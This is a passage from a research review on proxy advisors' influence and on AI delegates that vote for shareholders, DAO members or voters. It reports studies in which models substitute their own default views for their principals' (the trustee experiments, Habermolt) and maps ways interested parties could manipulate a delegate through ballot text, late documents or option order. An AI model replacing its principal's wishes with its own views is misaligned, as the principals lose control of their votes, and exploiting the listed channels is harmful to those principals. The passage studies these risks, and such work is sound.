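The most widely quoted count of robo-voting, the practice of automatically following a proxy advisor, comes from *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018). Its publisher, the American Council for Capital Formation (ACCF), is a think tank that wants tighter control of proxy advisors. Matsusaka and Shu describe ACCF as corporate-funded in *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Their own count covers 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds. Rose applied a stricter test than ACCF in *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. A fellowship from the University of Southern California's business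 school supported Shu's 2020 paper.

| Source | Years of votes | Test for robo-voting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Council for Capital Formation | 2012–2018 | Over 95% agreement with ISS | 175 institutions managing over $5 trillion |
| Rose | 2019–2020 | At least 99.5% agreement with the "for" recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis | 114 institutions managing $5.01 trillion in 2020 |
| Shu | 2006–2017 | Almost complete agreement with ISS | 12% of ISS's fund customers in 2006, 23% in 2017 |
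| Matsusaka and Shu | 2008–2021 | At least 99% agreement with an advisor or with management | 33% of fund families in 2021, casting between 1% and 2% of votes |

ACCF's 95 percent threshold is too low to identify robo-voting. Most items on a ballot are routine, so investors who decide independently agree with ISS most of the time. Vanguard, which has its own voting team and buys research from both advisors, voted with ISS 94 percent of the time in Rose's data. Raising the threshold to 99 percent reduces ACCF's count from 175 institutions to 82, and their assets from over $5 trillion to over $1.3 trillion.

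Rose's threshold is much stricter, but it covers only cases where the advisor recommended a vote in favor. A fund that always sides with management would match ISS on nearly every management proposal that ISS supports. It might miss the threshold only because of the few shareholder proposals that ISS supports and management opposes. Matsusaka and Shu counted such funds separately and found that 6 percent of fund families robo-voted with management in 2021, compared with 22 percent for ISS and 4 percent for Glass Lewis.

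The trillions of dollars in the think tanks' reports also overstate robo-voters' power at any one meeting, because those sums cover everything the institutions manage, not just the shares they vote. Robo-voting funds are numerous but mostly small. Matsusaka and Shu measured votes directly and found that in 2021, funds that robo-voted with ISS cast 1.1 percent of the votes at an average company, and those that robo-voted with Glass Lewis cast 0.2 percent. Robo-voters of all kinds held more votes than the winning margin in fewer than 2 percent of elections.

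This estimate leaves out pension funds, which Matsusaka and Shu suspect of a good deal of robo-voting, and funds that study a few topics and automate the rest. Rose describes a possible example of such partial automation. The State of Wisconsin Investment Board, which invests public pension money, agreed with only 94 percent of ISS's "for" recommendations in 2020, well below Rose's threshold. But over five years it matched ISS almost perfectly on 34 percent of proposal topics, including whether directors could work for competitors, where it matched ISS on all 275 votes. Rose takes this as a sign that nobody reviewed those votes independently. The board told the SEC that its staff decide votes under its own guidelines and routinely vote against their advisor's recommendations. Both accounts could be true if the guidelines adopt ISS's view on some topics.

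### Votes cast within three days

Another approach is to look at when votes arrive. In a 2018 paper commissioned by ACCF, Placenti, a partner at the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reported on a survey in which four law firms asked 100 companies about the 2016 and 2017 voting seasons. Thirty-five of the companies reported a total of 93 recommendations against their boards' positions. Within three business days of such a recommendation from ISS, investors had cast an average of 15.3 percent of the total vote in line with it in 2016, and 19.3 percent in 2017.

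Placenti acknowledges that the sample was small and not random, which rules out statistically significant conclusions. Many of the companies also had a grievance, because they wanted more time to reply to ISS. The survey had no comparison group, and some investors vote soon after they receive research, whatever it recommends. Three days is also long enough to read a report. The survey does show that a company's reply can arrive after a large group of investors has voted.

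How soon a fund votes after a recommendation is also a poor measure of whether its voting is automated, because software can be set to submit ballots later. Most funds on Glass Lewis's voting platform had set it to submit their ballots four days before the meeting, regardless of when the recommendation came out.

### Automatic voting under custom policies

Proxy advisors reply that much of this automatic voting carries out clients' own decisions rather than deferring to the advisor, because the software applies rules that the clients chose. At an SEC roundtable in 2018, the head of ISS said that 87 percent of the shares it voted followed clients' custom policies. The head of Glass Lewis said that at least 80 percent of its clients' voting was customized.

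Hu and colleagues tested this with Glass Lewis's own records of 333 institutions and 25,046 funds from 2011 to 2017. The records include the date each fund's votes were submitted, which is better evidence than any agreement rate of whether somebody handled a ballot. On average, funds submitted only 36 percent of their ballots by hand. The platform automatically submitted the rest with the votes it had filled in. Hu and colleagues inferred this from the dates, so they counted some hand-cast ballots as automatic because those ballots arrived on the scheduled day.

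Custom policies changed many automatic votes, especially on subjects that divide investors. Among funds without a custom policy, 95.4 percent of the automatic ballots matched Glass Lewis's standard recommendations on every item, compared with 74.5 percent among funds with one. That second share fell to 58.6 percent when the ballot included an environmental or social proposal, and to 62.6 percent when it included a shareholder proposal on corporate governance.

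Placenti objects that many custom policies differ only slightly from the advisor's standard one. This was true of some Glass Lewis clients, since about 28 percent of institutions had made only light changes and their automatic ballots still matched the standard advice 80 to 90 percent of the time. But larger institutions customized more. Those with medium or heavy customization held 77 percent of the assets, and their automatic ballots matched the standard advice 67 percent of the time.

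These findings suggest that the agreement studies misclassify funds in both directions. They count a fund as a robo-voter even if its staff read every report and kept agreeing with ISS, and they miss a fund that wrote its own rules years ago and hasn't looked at a ballot since. The custom-policy reply convincingly answers the charge that clients blindly adopt the advisor's opinions, but it doesn't show that anyone checked whether the advisor had applied the client's rules correctly.

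Glass Lewis supplied the data, and the results help its case. Hu and colleagues could not see the custom policies and knew which funds had one only as of 2020 and 2022, although they found signs that most had customized all along. ISS's clients may differ from Glass Lewis's, but ISS reported a similar figure for 2022, when 86 percent of the shares it processed were linked to custom policies.

Investors' own accounts also support the advisors' position. IR Magazine's *Only one in five investors vote based on proxy advisers' policies* reports a survey of 1,086 investors by the data firm Proxy Insight, but doesn't give the year. In the survey, 20.6 percent used an advisor's policy, 70.9 percent used their own and 8.5 percent left the decision to another manager. Investors that use their own policy may still have an advisor apply it automatically, so some of the 70.9 percent may not review their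 votes.

### Influence in the 2025 and 2026 voting seasons

Several large investors publicly broke with ISS and Glass Lewis before the 2026 proxy season, and federal agencies pressured both firms. Accounts differ on whether the firms' influence fell as a result.

Teneo's *Staying Alive* (2026) concludes that ISS kept its influence. Teneo, which advises companies, examined annual meetings of S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026. Shareholder opposition was higher than in 2025 on the pay plans and the environmental and social proposals where ISS recommended against management. But in director elections, the gap in support between directors ISS favored and those it opposed narrowed from 18.1 points in 2023 to about 13 in 2024 and 2025, and 12.6 in 2026. Morrison's *ISS Maintains Influence on 2026 Voting Outcomes* (2026) notes that ISS kept its influence despite growing competition from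 AI voting tools.

In *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (2026), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the pay consultancy Semler Brossy reports that proxy advisors' influence has declined slowly over several years. It looked only at say-on-pay votes, comparing support by what the advisor recommended. In a passage that *Equity Plan Proposals* (2026) quotes, it says the decline has sped up as large asset managers have developed their own approaches to voting.

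Both firms measured the raw gap in support, which has the same weakness as the 20.3-point gap that Choi and colleagues began with. The raw gap also changes when ISS becomes more or less selective. If ISS stops opposing borderline pay plans and objects only to the worst ones, average shareholder opposition to the plans it objects to will rise, even if no shareholder gives its advice more weight than before. Teneo's results fit this pattern, because opposition rose where ISS objected less often and the gap narrowed where it objected more. In the version of its analysis on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Teneo says the remaining objections matched investors' priorities more closely, which would raise agreement without any change in influence.

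Nobody appears to have repeated a causal study on votes from 2025 or 2026. The narrower gap in director elections is weak evidence that proxy advisors' influence has declined somewhat since 2023, but there is no good evidence that it has collapsed.

### What this evidence implies for AI delegates

These studies measure deference to advice, but not how often somebody corrupts it. Malenko and Shen estimate how votes change when ISS recommends against a pay plan for a reason unrelated to the plan's quality. Clients would probably follow ISS in the same way if the reason were a misleading document, at least until they found out. But the study's cutoff design does not show how often a misleading document would succeed.

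An attempt to influence a delegate moves more votes on average when it is more likely to change the delegate's advice and when a larger share of votes follows that advice. The record of proxy advisors helps estimate that share. To estimate how likely an attempt is to change the advice, researchers need to run experiments in which they vary what the interested party does and observe whether the delegate's advice changes.

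The share of votes that follow the advice could also be quite different for AI delegates. When a delegate casts votes without review, every vote it controls follows its decision. When it only recommends, the findings on voting platforms suggest that the share depends a good deal on whether the principal starts from a blank ballot or a completed one. Malenko and Shen found that ISS had more influence at companies whose institutional shareholders had small stakes or traded often, presumably because these shareholders had little reason to do their own research. Such investors also have the most to gain from a cheap AI delegate.

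Deference to AI delegates may in principle be easier to measure than deference to proxy advisors. The software can record each recommendation beside the final vote, and an operator could withhold recommendations from a random group of consenting users to see how they vote without them. Outside researchers will find deference harder to measure. Nearly every study of proxy advisors compares votes with one standard recommendation, but Glass Lewis is giving up standard policies, partly because AI has made highly customized voting practical, according to the National Law Review's *Glass Lewis Abandons Benchmark Voting Policies* (2025). If every principal receives private advice, researchers will need the operator's records to tell whether anyone followed it.

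## How companies and activists influence proxy advisors

Companies and activists can try to sway a proxy advisor by buying its services, hiring consultants who know its methods, lobbying it to change its policies or disputing its advice. A company can also change its own practices to fit the advisor's rules. Researchers have studied all of these tactics, but consulting contracts and private meetings leave few public records, so they have mostly had to study them from the outside.

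### Consulting sold to the companies under review

In 2013, ISS earned about 30 percent of its revenue from consulting for companies on matters such as executive pay. ISS keeps the names of these clients confidential, so outside researchers can't directly test for favoritism by comparing its recommendations for clients with those for other companies.

*Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) describes how the finance professor Tao Li tested whether ISS favored its consulting clients. Glass Lewis entered the market in 2003 and sold no consulting at the time. Once it covered a company, investors could compare its report with ISS's, and an overly favorable ISS report would stand out. If ISS had been favoring its clients, its reports on them should have toughened more than its reports on other companies when Glass Lewis coverage began.

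Li treated the 1,000 largest companies as likely ISS clients, because ISS had said that most of its corporate clients were large. He then compared how ISS's advice between 2004 and 2011 changed at large and smaller companies after Glass Lewis began covering them. Li estimated that ISS's support for shareholder proposals on governance rose by 11.9 percentage points more at the large companies. ISS's opposition to executive pay plans also rose by 4.3 points more at those companies, a sizable change given that it opposed only 19 percent of such plans overall.

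Li found no such effect in director elections as a whole, where ISS's rules are fairly explicit, but did find one for first-time candidates, who have no record on the board for investors to check. This fits the idea that favoritism is easier where clients have trouble spotting it.

The main weakness of Li's study is that it uses company size as a proxy for being a consulting client. ISS might have worked harder on large companies after 2003 because a poor report on a famous company would embarrass it most. This explanation is less natural than favoritism, since it requires ISS's careless errors to have favored management, but the study can't rule it out. Li deals more convincingly with the objection that consulting clients had received good advice and deserved better recommendations, because a competitor's arrival would not make them deserve less.

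In its defense, ISS cites a firewall that it describes as legal, physical and technological. That firewall dates from the early 1990s, so it was already in place when the pattern Li found arose. Although a firewall can stop a consultant from asking an analyst for a favor, the analyst can still guess that a large company is probably a client, and the same owners still profit from both businesses. Lee and Souther note that Glass Lewis has since started consulting too, so investors can no longer count on it as a competitor without that conflict.

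### Consultants who work for the company

Many companies disclose in their proxy statements that they have hired an outside governance consultant, though they rarely say which one. Lee and Souther asked whether ISS departs from its published guidelines when a company has hired such a consultant.

Lee and Souther used Llama 3.3, a language model that Meta released in December 2024, to find out what ISS's guidelines implied for each shareholder proposal. They gave the model the proposal, the sponsor's argument, the board's reply and ISS's guideline for that year, and required it to answer "For" or "Against" without explanation. Because no fees depended on its answers, they treat them as a benchmark free of financial conflicts.

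The study matched 4,566 of 5,185 proposals from 2009 to 2021 to a guideline, and on those the model agreed with ISS 75 percent of the time. (The study's summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, gives 74 percent, and an earlier abstract by Lee and Souther gave 79.) A rule that always answered "For" would have agreed with ISS about as often, because ISS supported 74.1 percent of all the proposals. The choice of model also matters, since Alibaba's Qwen3 agreed with ISS only 66 percent of the time when given the same guidelines.

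Llama's answers contained some information that ISS's advice lacked. Among proposals that ISS supported, those the model also supported received an average of 40.2 percent of the vote, compared with 33.9 percent for those the model opposed. But the benchmark is so rough that any single disagreement is weak evidence that ISS broke its own rules.

The consultant finding is based on 507 proposals at companies that disclosed a consultant. ISS opposed a proposal that the model supported in 19.9 percent of these cases, compared with 12.3 percent at other companies. Such disagreements favor managers, who oppose nearly all shareholder proposals. The published agreement rates imply that the reverse, in which ISS supported a proposal and the model did not, happened in about 10 percent of cases at companies that disclosed a consultant and 13 percent elsewhere. Both differences favor management. The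 first, which amounts to about 39 proposals over 13 years, remained after adjustment for the characteristics of the company and the proposal.

Lee and Souther say this doesn't show that anyone bought a recommendation. They don't know who the consultants were or whether ISS had sold these companies anything. Companies with consultants also wrote longer replies to shareholder proposals, and may well have opposed the proposals more strongly in other ways that nobody recorded.

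ISS may also have had information that the model lacked. Suppose a proposal asks a company to require its executives to hold their shares longer. A consultant helps the company draft a strict holding rule, and the company explains the details to ISS in a call. ISS opposes the proposal because the company has already done most of what it asks. The model has only the proxy statement, which mentions the rule briefly, so it supports the proposal. The consultant has changed ISS's recommendation by helping the company improve its policy and explain it well, but in Lee and Souther's data this case would look exactly like a purchased favor.

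ISS's guidelines have meanwhile become vaguer, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The share of its guidelines on shareholder proposals that call for a case-by-case decision rose from about 15 percent in 2010 to nearly 45 percent in 2021. For example, on proposals that would require executives to keep some of their shares, ISS considers whether the company has "rigorous" ownership guidelines or a "meaningful" retention ratio. Two analysts could both follow this guideline and disagree about whether a 25 percent ratio is meaningful.

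Vague guidelines let proxy advisors take each company's situation into account, and critics have long complained that advisors apply the same rule to companies in very different situations. Lee and Souther offer no evidence that ISS loosened its wording so it could do favors. But when an advisor has more discretion, interested parties can argue over more of its decisions, and outsiders have fewer clear rules to check those decisions against. Clear wording doesn't fully protect against this, since in several of the early years ISS opposed some proposals that its guidelines supported without any stated exception.

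### Pressure from investors and activists

Activists, by contrast, want ISS to support more shareholder proposals. The best evidence that they may have succeeded comes from *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?* (Matsusaka and Shu, 2022), which examines whether advice leads funds to vote as they would have after doing their own research.

Matsusaka and Shu counted a fund as informed about a company if server logs showed that it had downloaded the company's proxy statement from EDGAR, the SEC's public database, before the meeting. For each ballot item, they then compared the direction in which reading the statement shifted votes with the direction in which advice shifted them. Suppose 50 percent of funds that neither read the statement nor bought advice support a proposal for an independent chair, compared with 30 percent of readers and 60 percent of ISS's clients. Matsusaka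 and Shu would say that ISS's advice distorted the vote, because it raised support while reading lowered it.

The data covered more than 6 million votes by 155 fund families between 2004 and 2017. ISS's advice moved votes in the same direction as reading did on 47 percent of items, and Glass Lewis's did so on 54 percent. Chance alone would give about 50 percent, so ISS did slightly worse than chance overall. It did much worse on some topics, such as corporate lobbying proposals, where its advice pointed away from the informed vote 72 percent of the time.

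Funds that read proxy statements are larger and hold bigger stakes, so they may already have had different preferences from other funds. To account for this, Matsusaka and Shu compared how the same fund voted in the same year at companies whose proxy statements it had read and at companies whose statements it had not. On the ten common proposal topics they examined, the effect of reading shrank but mostly remained.

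Another weakness of the study's definition of "informed" is that management writes most of a proxy statement. Funds that downloaded the statement were 8.7 percentage points more likely to side with management on shareholder proposals, but no more likely to support its directors. Some of what the study counts as information may therefore be persuasion by an interested party.

Matsusaka and Shu explain ISS's record by pointing to socially responsible funds, which pursue social goals alongside financial returns. Among funds that read the proxy statement and had no advisor, socially responsible ones were 18 to 22 percentage points more likely than others to support proposals on the ten topics. ISS's advice usually moved votes in the direction these funds preferred, while Glass Lewis's usually moved them the other way.

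These funds cast only about 5 percent of the votes in the sample, but ISS may have catered to them because many of its other clients cared little about the advice. Matsusaka and Shu cite estimates that ISS charged an average of $161,000 for processing a client's votes and only $69,000 for advice. A client that mainly wants its ballots submitted cheaply won't leave over slanted advice, but a socially responsible fund might. This resembles the theoretical result that an advisor gives extra weight to the clients who care most. Activists would also have reason to press ISS, because its robo-voting clients follow whatever it recommends.

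Matsusaka and Shu call this evidence suggestive, and it is weaker than their evidence on the direction of advice. Their only direct evidence that activists pressed ISS is anecdotal. The same pattern would appear if ISS's analysts believed these proposals were good for shareholders.

Advisors can also point out that responding to investors is part of their job. Shu found that advisors were more likely to change a recommendation after many investors had disagreed with it. This is reassuring if the objections come from a broad range of clients, but less so if a campaign has recruited a few vocal clients to answer the advisor's policy survey while the rest ignored it.

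Consulting fees and activist pressure push proxy advisors in opposite directions, so their effects could cancel out when votes are averaged. An advisor might favor management on a consulting client's pay plan and activists on a climate proposal, and still look balanced over a few thousand votes.

### Disputing a recommendation

A company that learns of negative advice has little time to change it. Corporate Board Member's *Developing An Effective Response Plan To Proxy Advisor 'Against'* recommends that boards decide within 48 to 72 hours whether to contact the advisor and file a public reply, then spend about a week talking to shareholders and tracking the votes. A company that sees a draft report can object before the advisor's clients read it, but many don't get that chance. In the survey described in ACCF's *New Report Highlights Impact & Extent of Flawed Proxy Advisor Recommendations*,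 84 percent of companies said Glass Lewis gave them no notice of an adverse recommendation. All of them wanted at least three business days to respond.

Researchers can't observe the private calls, but they can read the replies that companies file publicly with the SEC as supplements to their proxy statements. *Firm Responses to Proxy Advisor Recommendations* (Ertimur, Kim and Pawliczek, 2025) examines 3,575 cases from 2011 to 2022 in which ISS or Glass Lewis opposed a company's executive pay. Companies filed a rebuttal in about 11 percent of these cases. The rate was 18.8 percent when only ISS opposed the pay and 2.4 percent when only Glass Lewis did, presumably because Glass Lewis influences fewer votes and a public reply draws attention to its criticism.

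The advisor changed its recommendation after 32 of these filings, or 8 percent. When it did, support for the pay plan was about 25 percent higher. Companies that filed but didn't get a reversal received no more support than those that didn't file, and when both advisors were opposed, they received about 5 percent less. The filings didn't necessarily cause the lower support, because companies can see early vote counts, and those already heading for a poor result may have been the most likely to file.

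An 8 percent chance of a 25 percent gain in support works out to an average gain of about 2 percent. That is a small return, but writing a rebuttal costs a large company very little, and Ertimur and colleagues suggest that some companies may be gambling on a reversal. The 8 percent figure is also one of the few available estimates of how often proxy advisors change their recommendations after an open attempt to persuade them. It includes cases where the company was right, and it leaves out private contacts, which could succeed more or less often.

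The reversals offer some support for the advisors' claim that talking to companies helps them correct mistakes. Filings that preceded a reversal were more likely to discuss pay disclosures and employment agreements, where a company can point to a specific document. They were less likely to contain arguments about the company's performance or the advisor's choice of peer companies, which are largely matters of judgment. But nobody has established how many of the 32 original recommendations contained errors.

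A complaint doesn't prove that the advisor made an error. ACCF (2023) counted 64 filings disputing advice in the 2023 season, including one in which a company accused an advisor of "egregious factual errors" in valuing share awards. The advisor kept its recommendation. The filing shows what the company believed, but not whether the advisor had a good answer or was being stubborn.

Corrections from companies can also make advice both more accurate and more biased. Suppose an advisor makes 100 factual errors in a season, half of which hurt management and half of which help it. Companies get 40 of the harmful errors corrected and keep quiet about the helpful ones. The advisor is left with only 60 errors, but 50 of them favor management. Its clients are still better off, as long as the remaining errors don't fall on the votes that matter most. The sponsor of a shareholder proposal can report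 the errors that management leaves alone, but a pay plan often has no organized opponent to do so.

### Changing the company to fit the guidelines

A company can also win a favorable recommendation by making the change the advisor wants. In early March 2011, Disney urged shareholders to disregard ISS's advice to vote against its executive pay. Sixteen days later, Disney removed the pay feature that ISS objected to, and ISS changed its recommendation the same day.

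In *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013) studied 2,008 large and medium-sized American companies facing their first mandatory pay votes in 2011. They found that many companies changed their pay plans to match proxy advisors' policies before ISS had commented on the plans. Advisors had published these policies in advance, so boards could predict the objections. The companies most likely to make changes were those that could expect a negative recommendation and whose shareholders tended to follow ISS. In a 2012 survey that the paper cites, more than 70 percent of directors and executives said that advisors' policies or guidance had influenced their pay programs.

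On the day a company announced a pay change that matched the advisors' policies, its risk-adjusted return was 0.44 percentage points lower than that of companies announcing unrelated pay changes, or $44 million for a company worth $10 billion. Larcker and colleagues conclude that the policies pushed boards into worse pay plans. Investors may also have taken the announcement as a sign that the board expected trouble with its shareholders, which would be bad news even if the new plan were better. It is hard to separate these explanations using a one-day price change, and Larcker and colleagues acknowledge that others are possible.

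In *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement*, Dey, Starkweather and White (2022) reached a more favorable conclusion about a different ISS policy. When support for a company's pay plan falls below 70 percent, ISS reviews how the board responds. It expects the next proxy statement to report how many shareholders the company spoke to, what they objected to and what the company did about it. If ISS finds the response inadequate, it may oppose the next pay plan and the directors responsible for it.

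Like Malenko and Shen, Dey and colleagues compared companies on either side of a cutoff, with 209 just below 70 percent and 217 just above it. The companies below the cutoff were 16.7 percentage points more likely to report discussions with shareholders the following year, and the difference lasted after ISS stopped checking. Chief executives' pay at these companies later fell relative to the others. Glass Lewis has a similar policy with a higher cutoff, but its effect was smaller and did not last.

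Some of this could be just a change in wording. The main measure is whether words such as "engage" and "feedback" appear near "shareholder" in a document that ISS has said it will read, and a company can add those words without listening to anyone. But the reviewed companies also reported speaking to investors who held about 7 percent more of their shares, a figure that would be risky to invent in an SEC filing. Together with the cuts in pay, this suggests that many companies responded to their shareholders.

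ISS's pay guidelines favored particular features whatever the company's circumstances, but under its 70 percent rule, ISS told boards to ask their own shareholders what was wrong. This difference may explain the results. An advisor can do good by making companies adapt to its rules, as long as shareholders want what the rules require.

Companies' adaptation to an advisor's policies becomes a problem when they satisfy a rule without changing what it was meant to change. Suppose an advisor favors pay plans in which at least half of the share awards depend on performance. A board could attach targets to its existing awards and set them so low that executives are almost certain to meet them. The advisor would then recommend voting for the plan, and the executives would keep their pay. The advisor would have applied its policy correctly, without being bribed or deceived, but a shareholder who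 understood the targets would probably reject its advice.

### Where the same channels reach an AI delegate

Each of these channels has a counterpart among the points at which an interested party could reach an AI delegate.

| Channel with a proxy advisor | Point of entry with an AI delegate | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying consulting services | The firm that builds or runs the delegate | An issuer is also a large customer of the operator's software business |
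| Hiring a governance consultant | The ballot text | A consultant tries drafts of the board's reply on the same model |
| Pressing for new policies | The delegate's instructions or the principal's stated preferences | A campaign lobbies the operator to change its default policy, or gives users a statement of values to paste in |
| Filing a rebuttal | The other sources the delegate reads | A company posts new material just before the delegate votes |
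| Adapting to guidelines | The voting policy, through the company's practices and disclosures | A company adopts a label that the policy rewards |

Consultants have begun to advise companies on how to deal with AI in proxy voting. Sodali & Co's *The new proxy advisory landscape and its expected impact on issuers* recommends making meeting materials "machine-legible". *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* tells companies and activists to approach AI as deliberately as they have approached proxy advisors.

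Late rebuttals could matter more with AI delegates. Investors who vote soon after ISS publishes its report, and never look again, miss any later rebuttal. A delegate can reread everything an hour before the deadline, so it can take account of a late correction, but it could also be misled by a document that nobody has had time to answer.

According to Sodali & Co, Glass Lewis plans to offer several research perspectives from 2027, including a management-aligned one and one focused on sustainability. Pressure on any single policy may then matter less. Activists would gain little by changing a perspective whose clients already agree with them, and would find the management-aligned one harder to change. They would still have reason to influence any factual research that the perspectives share.

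A company has to know a delegate's policy to adapt to it. ISS publishes its guidelines, so companies can design pay plans around them. An investor can keep a delegate's instructions private, but if many investors use the default settings, a company could open its own account and learn most of the policy by asking its own delegate about a few dozen invented pay plans.

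## Experiments on AI delegates: faithfulness and resistance to manipulation

When an AI delegate votes against its principal's wishes, an interested party may have influenced it, or it may have misjudged what the principal wanted. To tell which, researchers need to know how the same delegate votes when nobody interferes. They can find out by having it vote on the same ballot twice, once with an attack and once without. This comparison isn't possible with the record of proxy advisors, because nobody can rerun the 2011 pay votes without the lobbying. Experimenters have also measured faithfulness, meaning how often a delegate's votes match the ones its principal would cast.

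### Predicting a person's policy choices

Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), describes an early test of faithfulness, first published in 2024 with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website were shown pairs of proposals from the candidates' programs and picked the one they preferred. They made 8,719 choices from a pool of 67 proposals.

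The experimenters fine-tuned (further trained) six language models on the choices of half the participants. Each model then predicted the choices of the other half from personal details such as age, education and political leaning. LLaMA-2 was right 77 percent of the time and the next three models about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The models predicted participants' choices better than a party-line rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumes that left-leaning participants always prefer proposals from Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's program and that conservatives always prefer those from Jair Bolsonaro's. When left-leaning participants chose one of Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and LLaMA-2 about 86 percent. The models also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot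 predict.

So the models had learned something about people beyond their party leaning. They still got roughly a quarter of the choices wrong, and they did worse for conservatives and for people without a college education. Before fine-tuning, the models always picked whichever proposal came first. Even after fine-tuning, when the order changed, some models gave the same answer in fewer than 70 percent of cases. Whoever decides the order of options on a ballot could exploit this without writing any text.

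Estimating what a group wants is easier than predicting what each member wants. The choices of only 5 percent of participants explained about 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267 participants. Adding the models' predictions for more people raised this to about 75 percent. Errors about individuals partly cancel out when the predictions are combined, but this doesn't help a principal whose delegate has misjudged them.

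These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2022 to 2024 and were given each person's demographics but none of their stated views. In a separate test, predictions about the group improved more when a model also had some of each participant's choices, which is closer to how a personal delegate would work. Nobody appears to have rerun the Brazilian test with 2026 models.

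The nearest recent equivalent is *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), which had Google's Gemini recommend a party to 6,022 respondents to a German election survey, based on their policy preferences and priorities. The study compared Gemini's recommendations with those of a formula that picks the party closest to the voter on the issues, using experts' ratings of party positions and giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about. Gemini and the formula agreed for just under 70 percent of voters. This is a stronger result than a direct comparison with the Brazilian figures suggests, since Gemini had several parties to choose from instead of two proposals.

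The disagreements tended to favor the far-right AfD, however. Gemini recommended it to 29 percent of respondents and the formula to 20 percent, while 15 percent said they had voted for it. Gemini hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and BSW. Some AfD voters may have hidden their vote from the survey, but that can't explain the gap between Gemini and the formula, which doesn't use reported votes. The study suggests that the AfD may feature more heavily in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may place other parties differently from the experts. If Gemini rates the center-right CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, for example, it would recommend the AfD to more anti-immigration voters. Either would be bias rather than capture, but a party that understood the cause could try to exploit it.

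### When the model's own views replace the principal's

A principal may want a delegate to vote as they would, or to use its own judgment about what is good for them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested how much this choice matters. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models then voted on each person's behalf under two kinds of instruction. In the condition the study calls "delegate", the model predicted how the person would vote. In the "trustee" condition, it rated from 0 to 100 how good a yes or no vote would be for the person in the short and the long term.

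In the simpler version of the trustee condition, a weight α combines the two estimates:

U = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit.

The vote goes to the option with the higher U. Suppose the model invents estimates of 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term for a yes vote, and 70 in the short term and 50 in the long term for a no vote. If α is 0.9, yes scores 44 and no scores 68, so the vote is no. If α is 0.1, yes scores 76 and no scores 52, so the same voter's vote is yes.

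Fulay and colleagues also recorded how each model voted with no voter to represent. These default votes leaned liberal on contested questions such as immigration and the minimum wage. GPT-4o's votes matched its own default 63 percent of the time when it predicted people's votes, and 83 percent when it acted as a trustee that gave most of the weight to the long term. The other three models shifted by 11 to 15 points. Averaged over the models, the shift was largest for Republicans, whose votes matched the default 19 percent of the time under prediction and nearly 62 percent under a long-term trustee. The match rate rose from 54 to 76 percent for people earning under $50,000 and fell from 92 to 86 percent for Democrats.

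The trustee instruction did help on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, where it generally moved votes toward the expert view. But the models' defaults matched the experts on all of those questions, so the experiment can't show whether the models reached the expert view by reasoning or just reverted to their defaults.

The voters in these experiments are invented, so the percentages may not hold for real people. GPT-4o may have written Republicans who are more alike than real ones, which would exaggerate the shift. The direction of the shift is more believable than its size because it appeared in all four models. An operator could add a sentence about clients' long-term interests to a delegate's instructions, and few clients would object. Yet that sentence could shift many votes toward whatever the developer had trained the model to favor.

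A model's defaults can also fill gaps in what an agent knows about its user, even when nobody tells the agent to use its own judgment. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Opinions within a discussion were more alike when agents wrote them from what they remembered about their users than when they wrote them after an interview on the topic (average similarity of 0.75 versus 0.65, where 1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. Giving an agent a longer profile of its user didn't make its opinions more distinctive.

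The website's agents were probably supplying some of the content themselves, because 36 people are unlikely to have started with the same words. Similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, though, since users might agree. Also, only 33 of the opinions came from interviews, and people who sit through an interview may hold more unusual views.

### An AI voter for DAOs

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The voter ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It received the proposal, comments from the DAO's forum, the running vote count and the results of similar proposals. It then chose the option it judged best for the organization's long-term growth. It had no individual principal, so the study compared its choices with the actual vote results.

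The AI voter matched 92.5 percent of the results, against an average of 76.6 percent for people who had voted at least five times. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage because the average counts every person equally, however many proposals they voted on. The study also reports how often people matched the result on each of four types of proposal. Weighted by the number of proposals of each type, those figures average about 88 percent.

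Most of the votes were also easy to predict, since the winning option on the typical proposal took 99 percent of the voting power. The AI voter matched the result on 99 percent of two-option proposals that called for a change, but on 64 percent of those that did not. An agent that approved almost everything would produce a similar pattern, and Capponi and colleagues don't report how such an agent would have scored.

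The 156 contested proposals, where the winning option had at most 60 percent of the voting power, are a better test, and they are also the votes an interested party would most want to influence. The AI voter matched the outcome of only 54 percent of them. Among the 118 with two options, it matched 58 percent, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so it may have done no better than chance.

The study reports that the prices of DAO tokens responded about as well to the AI voter's choices as to the actual results. This comparison provides little information because the AI voter's choices nearly always matched the results.

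The AI voter read both the DAO's forum and the running vote count, which an interested party can influence by posting or by voting early to create the appearance of momentum. Capponi and colleagues also ran it with only the information available before the discussion and voting. Its choice differed on 134 proposals, about 4 percent, and the extra information produced a net gain of about 26 matches. Ordinary forum traffic therefore rarely changed its vote, but nobody in the data was writing for an AI reader, so the comparison doesn't show what a deliberate campaign could do.

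### Separating manipulation from error

A high error rate can hide a good deal of manipulation. Suppose a delegate votes against its principal's wishes 25 percent of the time, and an attack raises this to 27 percent. A researcher comparing separate groups of attacked and clean ballots would need about 7,500 votes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

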